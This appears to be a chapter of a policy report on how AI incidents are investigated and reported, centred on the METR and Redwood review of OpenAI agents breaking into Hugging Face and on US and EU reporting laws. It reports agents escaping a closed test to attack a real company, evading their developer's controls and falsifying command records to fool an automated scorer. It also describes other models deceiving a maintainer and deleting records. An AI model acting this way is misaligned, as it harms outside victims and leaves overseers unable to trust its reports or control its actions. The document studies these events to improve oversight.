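The lecturer's group would be testing explanations of its own mistake. The lecturer would look careless if the prompt caused the incident, and the developer would if the model did. Every institution that investigates itself has this conflict of interest, and it is stronger for a company that sells the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Theirs is the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far.

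### The METR and Redwood investigation

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

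The agreement set seven questions. Six closely follow the ones METR had published the day before, and cover the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or cooperation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test contributed to the misconduct.

If the investigators had published after two days instead of returning, they would have seen roughly a fifth of the transcripts they eventually used. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the material was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set.

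OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of message boards during training in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. They had to request each dataset because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

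The most serious gap concerns the staff. The alert of 27 June falls within the agreed dates, but all seven questions are about the agents and their test, so the investigators did not examine why people let that run continue. Readers have only OpenAI's account of it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two reports. The outside investigators wrote 91 pages, mostly about one week, while OpenAI's 37 pages covered what happened before and after. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

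OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that, beyond the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

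### How independent were the investigators?

Wijk and colleagues say the exercise sets "an excellent precedent", and there are reasons to agree. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and answered their requests for more. They also found that the agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, which corrected the common explanation that they were trying to steal answers.

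Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this kind of work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Most of the argument applies equally to OpenAI.

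Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Refusing payment meets part of that standard. But METR also says on its home page that AI companies have provided access and computing credits for its research, which it could not easily replace.

The best evidence for the critics comes from the investigators. They write in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. But even an honest investigator has a reason to go easy on a company if it needs to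 be invited back to investigate the next incident.

The report is strong evidence about what the agents did, because the investigators had raw records and tested how complete those records were. It provides almost no independent evidence about how OpenAI managed the incident.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, with duties that include reporting incidents. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access because outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose early in development.

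The resulting arrangements differ in who may publish and what the company may remove.

| Arrangement | Access | Who publishes | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Six days on site, with data on request | The investigators | Any non-public information except the outline of scope and terms |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | METR, unless Anthropic vetoes it | Any part |
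| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six staff with employee-like access | METR, without a veto | Certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six staff for four months | Apollo Research, in two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Model versions and records from one large training run | METR | Confidential information |
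| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | The internal workings of models | Goodfire, though its main audience is OpenAI's staff | Confidential information |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), all four of the company's assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI can ask them to delay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out the scope of their projects.

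None of these newer arrangements is an incident investigation. METR was also due to investigate Anthropic's intrusions but does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. Its home page features the Hugging Face investigation but no equivalent for Anthropic, and METR's *Updates* lists none either. METR did publish reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are a much weaker check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe one of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they based it solely on Anthropic's own document.

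A company's formal powers over a review are a poor guide to how much of the evidence readers will see. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, three weeks after announcing the employee-like access. Companies will want to remove more when evaluators can see more. METR could at least disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

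A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redacted material. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it. White (2026) accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess. Companies have legitimate secrets, but Anthropic decided both what to keep secret and whether anyone could check that decision.

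Apollo Research says it cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This restriction would matter even more in an incident, because an investigator would rely mostly on such conversations to learn why staff let a run continue. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so, which is a useful safeguard.

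Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and clear routes for escalating concerns. Pilots lasting six weeks or four months do not yet meet these recommendations.

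Embedded evaluators could help greatly on the first day of an incident because they already know the systems and have signed the confidentiality agreements. They are less suitable as lead investigators because an evaluator who had approved a company's monitoring would have to judge their own approval if the monitoring failed. Aviation separates the role of approving systems from the role of investigating their failures.

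### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, along with serious accidents in other forms of transport. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The department also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so an accident may be partly the FAA's fault. When the board investigated the 1974 crash near Dulles Airport, its members disagreed about how far to blame the crew and how far to blame the controllers, a question the FAA could not have credibly settled itself.

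The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board can demand records and testimony, but it cannot fine anyone or make rules. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

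The board has far too few specialists to understand every engine and flight computer, so it borrows them through what it calls the party system:

1. The investigator in charge invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to become parties. The FAA always takes part.
2. Each party sends technical staff. It may not send lawyers or insurers.
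3. The parties' staff work in groups under NTSB investigators and help to collect and check the facts.
4. The board's own staff analyse those facts and write the report. Parties may submit their own proposed conclusions, but they do not take part in the board's analysis.

Only the National Transportation Safety Board may release information during one of its investigations. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that blew out of an airliner, because the company had given reporters non-public details.

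American law also prohibits anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, but the victims' families have to prove fault without the board's conclusion. The board can therefore name a probable cause without deciding who pays, and the parties have less reason to fight over the report's wording.

In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned that the party system creates a conflict of interest for parties facing expensive lawsuits, and urged the US National Transportation Safety Board to draw more on independent experts. This problem would be worse in AI, where a developer may be the only organisation that understands its model.

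Even so, the system would have improved the Hugging Face investigation considerably. OpenAI's engineers would have explained the logs, but OpenAI would not have chosen the dates, excluded its own decisions or edited the report. Hugging Face could also have been a party, since it held evidence that OpenAI lacked and had a strong interest in finding out why no one had stopped the agents after the warnings of May and June.

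### Would an AI equivalent work?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The board would have reviewed important systems before use, monitored them in operation and investigated failures. The NTSB only investigates failures, and an AI board should probably do the same, because a body that approves systems may later have to investigate its own approval. For that reason, AISI would be an awkward choice in Britain. It has the expertise, but it runs risky tests itself, caused one of the 2026 incidents and relies on developers' cooperation for access.

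In 2022, the United States set up a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of government officials and experts from private companies. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into US government email accounts. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it had no independent legal basis. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. An AI board would need a statute to protect its members from being dismissed in the same way.

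There are three main objections to an AI board.

Few people outside the leading AI companies have the expertise to investigate an advanced model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A board that hired former AI company staff would acquire the social ties that Gyges criticises. But outsiders have shown that they can do the work. One METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks. A board could hire such people, bar them from cases involving a recent employer, and have engineers from the company under investigation explain the records.

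Every outsider who sees a company's secrets is another possible source of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive details limited to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The NTSB's handling of cockpit recordings suggests a partial solution. The law forbids the agency to release the recordings, but it can listen to them and publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise read everything and publish what readers need, so the company would no longer decide alone what to withhold.

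**Speed.** The NTSB usually takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, and by then a developer may have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB normally publishes preliminary facts within about 30 days and can issue urgent recommendations at any point. Wijk and colleagues published their report four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI. Findings can still be useful long after the company has retired the model, because its rules about who can stop a run may still be unclear.

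Lack of expertise is the hardest of these problems to solve, because skilled investigators take years to train, while secrecy and speed depend mostly on the board's rules. A new board should therefore start with a few serious cases a year and let institutions investigate the rest, with some outside checking.

### Choosing between internal and outside review

Until such a board exists, each institution has to decide for itself how independent an investigation must be. That depends on how severe the harm was and whether the people who would commission the review made any of the decisions it would examine.

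| Kind of review | When it is enough | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The event affected nobody outside, the cause looks like an ordinary fault, and no senior person's decision is in question | The sandbox faults that Anthropic's unreleased models used without compromising an outside system |
| Outside review of an internal report | The event affected outsiders, but the harm was limited and the main facts are not in dispute | The false tip to the Philadelphia police; AISI's hacking exercise |
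| Fully outside investigation | Outsiders suffered serious harm, managers ignored or overruled a warning, similar incidents keep happening, or the institution's first account proved wrong | The attack on Hugging Face; Anthropic's four intrusions |

Any one of the conditions in the last row should be enough. Anthropic's intrusions meet several of them, because a model deleted a company's records, the incidents recurred over months, and Anthropic had to withdraw part of its first explanation. Its later analysis was thorough and often unflattering, so a company can investigate itself well. But outsiders could judge the quality of that analysis only from what Anthropic chose to publish.

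An outside review of an internal report is worth little if the reviewers see only the report. They should receive the underlying records, choose a random sample of runs to read in full, repeat the search for similar events, and speak to junior staff without managers present. The Hugging Face investigators needed more than four times as many transcripts as OpenAI first supplied, which shows why reviewers should not let the institution select the evidence.

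A fully outside investigation should meet stricter conditions:

- The investigators set the dates and questions, and can widen them if the evidence leads elsewhere.
- They can search and copy records themselves.
- The institution cannot dismiss them or end their access because it dislikes their findings.
- They control the text. The institution can ask them to remove personal data, security weaknesses and specific trade secrets, but somebody independent settles disputes, and the report states what is missing.
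- They have no equity in the institution, no recent job there and no hope of future contracts, and they did not design or approve the safeguards that failed.

The METR and Redwood investigation met few of these conditions, but it was still far better than no outside investigation. A company that cannot find fully independent experts in time should still bring in outsiders, publish the terms of the arrangement and say which questions nobody independent has examined. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Institutions should therefore publish a reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, as the Department of Transportation must do for the NTSB.

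### How a university could form a panel

A university has some advantages over a company in choosing investigators. It has experts in many departments, already appoints committees for misconduct cases, and can borrow people from other universities that do not compete with it for customers. But colleagues may depend on one another for grants and promotion, and everyone in a small computer science department may have worked with the researcher involved.

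The head of research, or another senior official with no part in the experiment, should appoint the panel. If that official approved the experiment or supervised its safeguards, the governing board should do it instead. Three members are enough for most cases:

- a chair from another university who has experience of investigating accidents or research problems;
- a researcher who has run tests of AI agents and can read transcripts critically;
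- a security specialist who can compare those transcripts with network logs.

No panel member should have recently written a paper or shared a grant with the people involved, or have a financial interest in the model's developer. The university should pay outside members a fixed fee from central funds, so that their pay doesn't depend on the research group or the result. Universities could also agree in advance to lend one another panel members, because it is hard to find three suitable people in the week after an incident.

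The developer should have a role like that of a party to an NTSB investigation. It can supply logs, explain how the model works and run tests that no one else can, and it should be able to correct factual errors. It should not sit on the panel or edit the analysis. The person or company the agent harmed should have the same chance to supply evidence and correct errors.

The university should put the panel's questions, access to records, right to publish and deadlines in writing before the investigation starts. It could reasonably ask for preliminary facts within 30 days and a full report within 90, with a public explanation for any delay. The questions should cover how staff designed, approved and monitored the experiment as well as what the agent did. If the panel finds signs that somebody falsified results or destroyed records, it should pass that evidence to the research integrity officer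 and keep looking for causes.

In the lecturer's case, an outside review of the group's own report would probably be enough. One researcher from another university and one security specialist could read the transcript, check the search for similar runs and interview the two students separately. If they learned that a student had warned the lecturer about the open connection a month earlier, or that the university had known about other break-ins and told nobody, the university should appoint a full panel.

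## Which incidents does the law require laboratories to report?

A university panel reports to the university that appointed it, and a company's investigators usually report to the company. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, but only California's was in force during 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of the intrusions disclosed that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered the California law's reporting requirement.

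### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois law's starting date as 1 January 2027, the same as New York's.

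All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena point out in their legal analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Any one of four events qualifies:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
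- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

California's whistleblower rules set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

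California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois will also allow 72 hours from a reasonable belief, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company in California could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident while its lawyers are still deciding whether the event meets the definition. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois leaves less room for that argument. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

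The report can be very short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may send corrections later. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised summaries, which California must produce every year from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. In California, members of the public can also report an incident through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the state does not have to review what they send. Neither state's law requires the developer to tell the victim.

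In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and neither law sets a penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report.

California's law places the reporting duty on the model's developer, even when someone else is running the model. If AISI's hacking exercise had produced a critical safety incident, Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models misbehaved, would have had to report it, but AISI, which ran the test, would not. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models trained with less computing power than the law's threshold, even if those models do the same damage.

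### Did the attack on Hugging Face qualify?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the shared definition to the attack and conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it. They rule out the first three categories because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth category, which applies only if all three of its elements are present.

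The first is deception of the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. That might count as deception, or the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task. Wijk and colleagues later found that some agents had falsified the record of their own commands, which strengthens the evidence for deception. The falsification seems to have been aimed mostly at an automated scorer, but OpenAI relied partly on that scorer to check the agents' work.

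The second element excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill and intended them to attack only practice targets in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, since nothing suggests that the test's designers planned for the agents to attack a real company or deceive OpenAI.

The third element, a demonstrated and material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. One could argue that the incident meets it, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both among the ways a catastrophe could happen. The cooperation of about 700 agents in a break-in is also new evidence of what such systems might do. However, Arnold and Llerena note that the financial harm was limited and that nearly every improvement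 in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions. The attack was also several steps away from an event that kills 50 people.

California took the narrower view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. No court has ruled on the question, but a developer could reasonably rely on Snow's statement in a similar case.

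The other incidents of 2026 fit the definition even less well. AISI's agent invented several people to deceive the maintainer of a software project, but the fourth category covers only deception of the system's developer. The Anthropic model that deleted a company's records caused real damage, but far less than the law's threshold for reporting. The false tip to the Philadelphia police does not come close to meeting the definition.

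Legislators chose some of these limits deliberately. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments to SB 53 restricted certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, and lowered a maximum penalty of $10 million. In 2024, the year before SB 53 passed, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener argues in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) that the veto was a mistake.

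### Should developers report incidents that cause no harm?

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the current definition requires a developer to know whether an event involved deception, and whether it points to a catastrophe, before it has to report anything. Governments want reports because they cannot answer those questions without more information. If the law requires reports only after mass casualties, officials will mostly receive information they have already seen on the news.

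They propose that developers report the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, even if nobody has been hurt. These would include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control should always qualify. Legislators could keep the existing narrow categories for more demanding disclosures, and let an agency revise the wider list as people learn which events matter. They also want agencies to be able to investigate, because a date and a brief summary would not show how OpenAI detected the attack or whether it had missed earlier warnings.

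The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but the developer would still have to judge what counts as unexpected or revealing, and a company that has often seen agents misbehave may no longer find it unexpected. Reliance on judgment also delayed the report of the Wisconsin bird flu incident. A legislature could avoid this problem by adding an observable trigger, such as an agent entering an outside system without the owner's permission.

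OpenAI, which had opposed the original SB 53, similarly called on California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It also wanted the law to cover conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, as Constantin describes. This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's database intrusion, but probably not the false police tip. AISI's case would be debatable, because the agent tried to persuade a person and did not break through a security control. A company also has an obvious interest in a definition that covers little beyond the kind of incident it has already disclosed.

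A serious objection to a wider duty is that reporting takes staff away from containing the incident, usually the people who understand it best. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice at first and the details once the incident is under control. They also think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could go into periodic reports with a more relaxed timetable. That is reasonable for reports to the government, but victims need to change their passwords on the first day, so a reporting law should set a separate and much shorter deadline for telling them.

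A wider duty may also produce more reports than anyone can use. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on related grounds, arguing that the law leaves room for experiments by basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This argument against covering test agents was stronger before July 2026, because several laboratories have now demonstrated the risk. Volume is still a concern, since a state emergency office may have few people who can tell an important report from a trivial one. NASA manages a far larger flow of aviation reports, but it employs specialists to read them.

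The most serious objection to making laboratories report the incidents they find is that it discourages them from looking. Anthropic found its four intrusions only by searching its old transcripts, and a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that tie reporting to a risk assessment but set no standard for its thoroughness, since a company can then reduce its obligations by assessing less. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments, and would let companies submit anonymised and combined reports so that none is worse off for having looked carefully. For test agents, the minimum could be a regular search of transcripts and network logs for contact with outside systems. A penalty for failing to search would then remove much of the incentive not to look.

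California may widen its law. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes an order that Newsom issued in September in response to the incidents. In November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include broader incident reporting, independently verified shutdown plans for models, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. These are recommendations, so the existing threshold still applies. New York may be able to move faster on some points because its law already lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including information about the aftermath of a critical safety incident. But an office that makes rules under a statute usually cannot change the statute's definitions, so New York may get more detail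 about the same small group of events.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of harm. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

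The definition requires actual harm, but it sets no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar figure. It also leaves "serious" open to interpretation. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how authorities in different countries could assess seriousness uniformly, since the whole reporting process depends on it.

The Act creates two reporting duties. The first applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and policing. They must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases. The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A laboratory hacking test would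 rarely fall under this duty, because the agent is not being used for any of the listed purposes.

The second duty matters more for the companies behind the 2026 incidents. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers that breach it.

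The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for the requirement to report without "undue delay". A company that signs the code promises to send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has the legal duty to report, but must show in some other way that it complies.

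The code expressly mentions cyberattacks, so it fits the Hugging Face case much better than the American laws do. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. However, the Act may not have applied at all, because it contains two exclusions for research.

One exclusion covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company that intends to sell its model cannot easily use it. The second covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, and OpenAI could plausibly invoke it for the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. But under the code, signatories should track serious incidents throughout a model's life, which suggests that the code's drafters did not expect reporting to begin only at release. Under the Act, this second exclusion also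 does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and it is unclear whether it covers a test that reaches the real world by accident.

A company that wants to avoid the argument can report anyway. Reporting early has little downside, and a regulator that learns of an attack from the newspapers will probably ask harder questions.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
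|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
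| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident with a system on the EU market | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
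| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### Federal inquiries and bills

The United States has no federal law that requires a developer to report an incident with an experimental AI system. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has instead used its general powers to demand information after incidents. In October 2026, CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" that the agency was seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

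The FTC can demand much more than a state incident report contains, including internal messages about why staff let a test continue. But the agency must know about an incident before it can ask about it, so its inquiries cannot replace a duty to report. It also looks for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that described its safeguards honestly and still lost control of an AI agent may have broken no rule that the FTC enforces, although the FTC could argue that careless testing was unfair to the people harmed.

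Members of Congress have made three proposals to give the government more direct oversight. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has the most bearing on research incidents. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an incident without waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. Liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent such attacks, but also a reason not to disclose one that the victim had not noticed. It would therefore work best alongside a duty to notify. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

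Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement alone would not have stopped any of the 2026 intrusions by unreleased models, which happened during testing. Like the other two bills, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards.

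### What remains for a university

AI laws impose almost no duties on a university that experiments with someone else's model. The lecturer whose agent entered a stranger's storage account has not trained a frontier model, so SB 53 does not apply. New York's law goes further and exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. In Europe, an agent that the group built only for research would probably fall under the scientific exclusion. The commercial model inside it may not be excluded, and its provider could have a duty to report the incident if the harm were serious. The lecturer should therefore tell the provider promptly so that it can report the incident if required.

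Older laws may still apply, most likely data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for personal data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, it must tell them too. When an agent copies a company's customer records, the duty to notify falls first on the company. The company can't do this until it knows about the breach, which is another reason for the university to warn it within a day. The university may also become responsible for the copied records once it holds them, so its data protection officer should decide with the company how to secure or delete them. American states have their own breach laws, which usually require whoever owns the data to notify individuals.

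The American and British statutes against hacking punish offenders but do not require a university to report itself. An offence generally requires intent to gain access without permission, so a lecturer who never meant the agent to use a stranger's password has a good defence. Staff who learn that the agent is inside the account and let it carry on are in a much weaker position. A lawyer may worry that a letter to the victim will become evidence in a lawsuit. The university can reduce that risk by giving the victim the facts they need and leaving out any opinion about fault. Saying nothing would be riskier if the victim later suffered harm that a warning could have prevented.

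Contracts may set the tightest deadlines. A cloud provider, the model's developer or the owner of a dataset may require immediate notice of a security incident, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the university reports late. US federal grant rules also require recipients to tell the funding agency about problems that will affect their ability to meet the project's objectives, which would cover an experiment the university has had to stop. A break-in that leaves the research on schedule might not need to be reported under these rules, even if it badly harmed somebody else.

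Before any agent runs, the legal office can list, for each project, who is entitled to notice of an incident, by when, and at what address. For the lecturer's group, the list would probably contain the model's developer, the university's insurer, the funder and a data protection authority. Nobody could have known in advance whose storage account would be involved, so the incident lead would have to add the owner on the day of the incident.

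## What do AI incident databases record, and what should a report contain?

With that list, the lecturer's group would know whom to tell about an incident, but not what to write. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, and their records are the closest thing to a standard form. But most of these organisations rely on news stories, so their records contain little of what another laboratory would need to prevent the same incident.

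### How the main collections gather and check cases

Work on the AI Incident Database began in 2018. Members of the public submit news stories and other reports. Editors review them and group reports of the same event under one incident number. The site also lists reports that may have problems, and shows how long after each event the first report appeared. Editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, ending at number 1618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). An earlier roundup ended at 1253 in October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), so the database grew by 365 incidents in nine months. The database's *Large language model developers* page now lists an incident numbered 1783.

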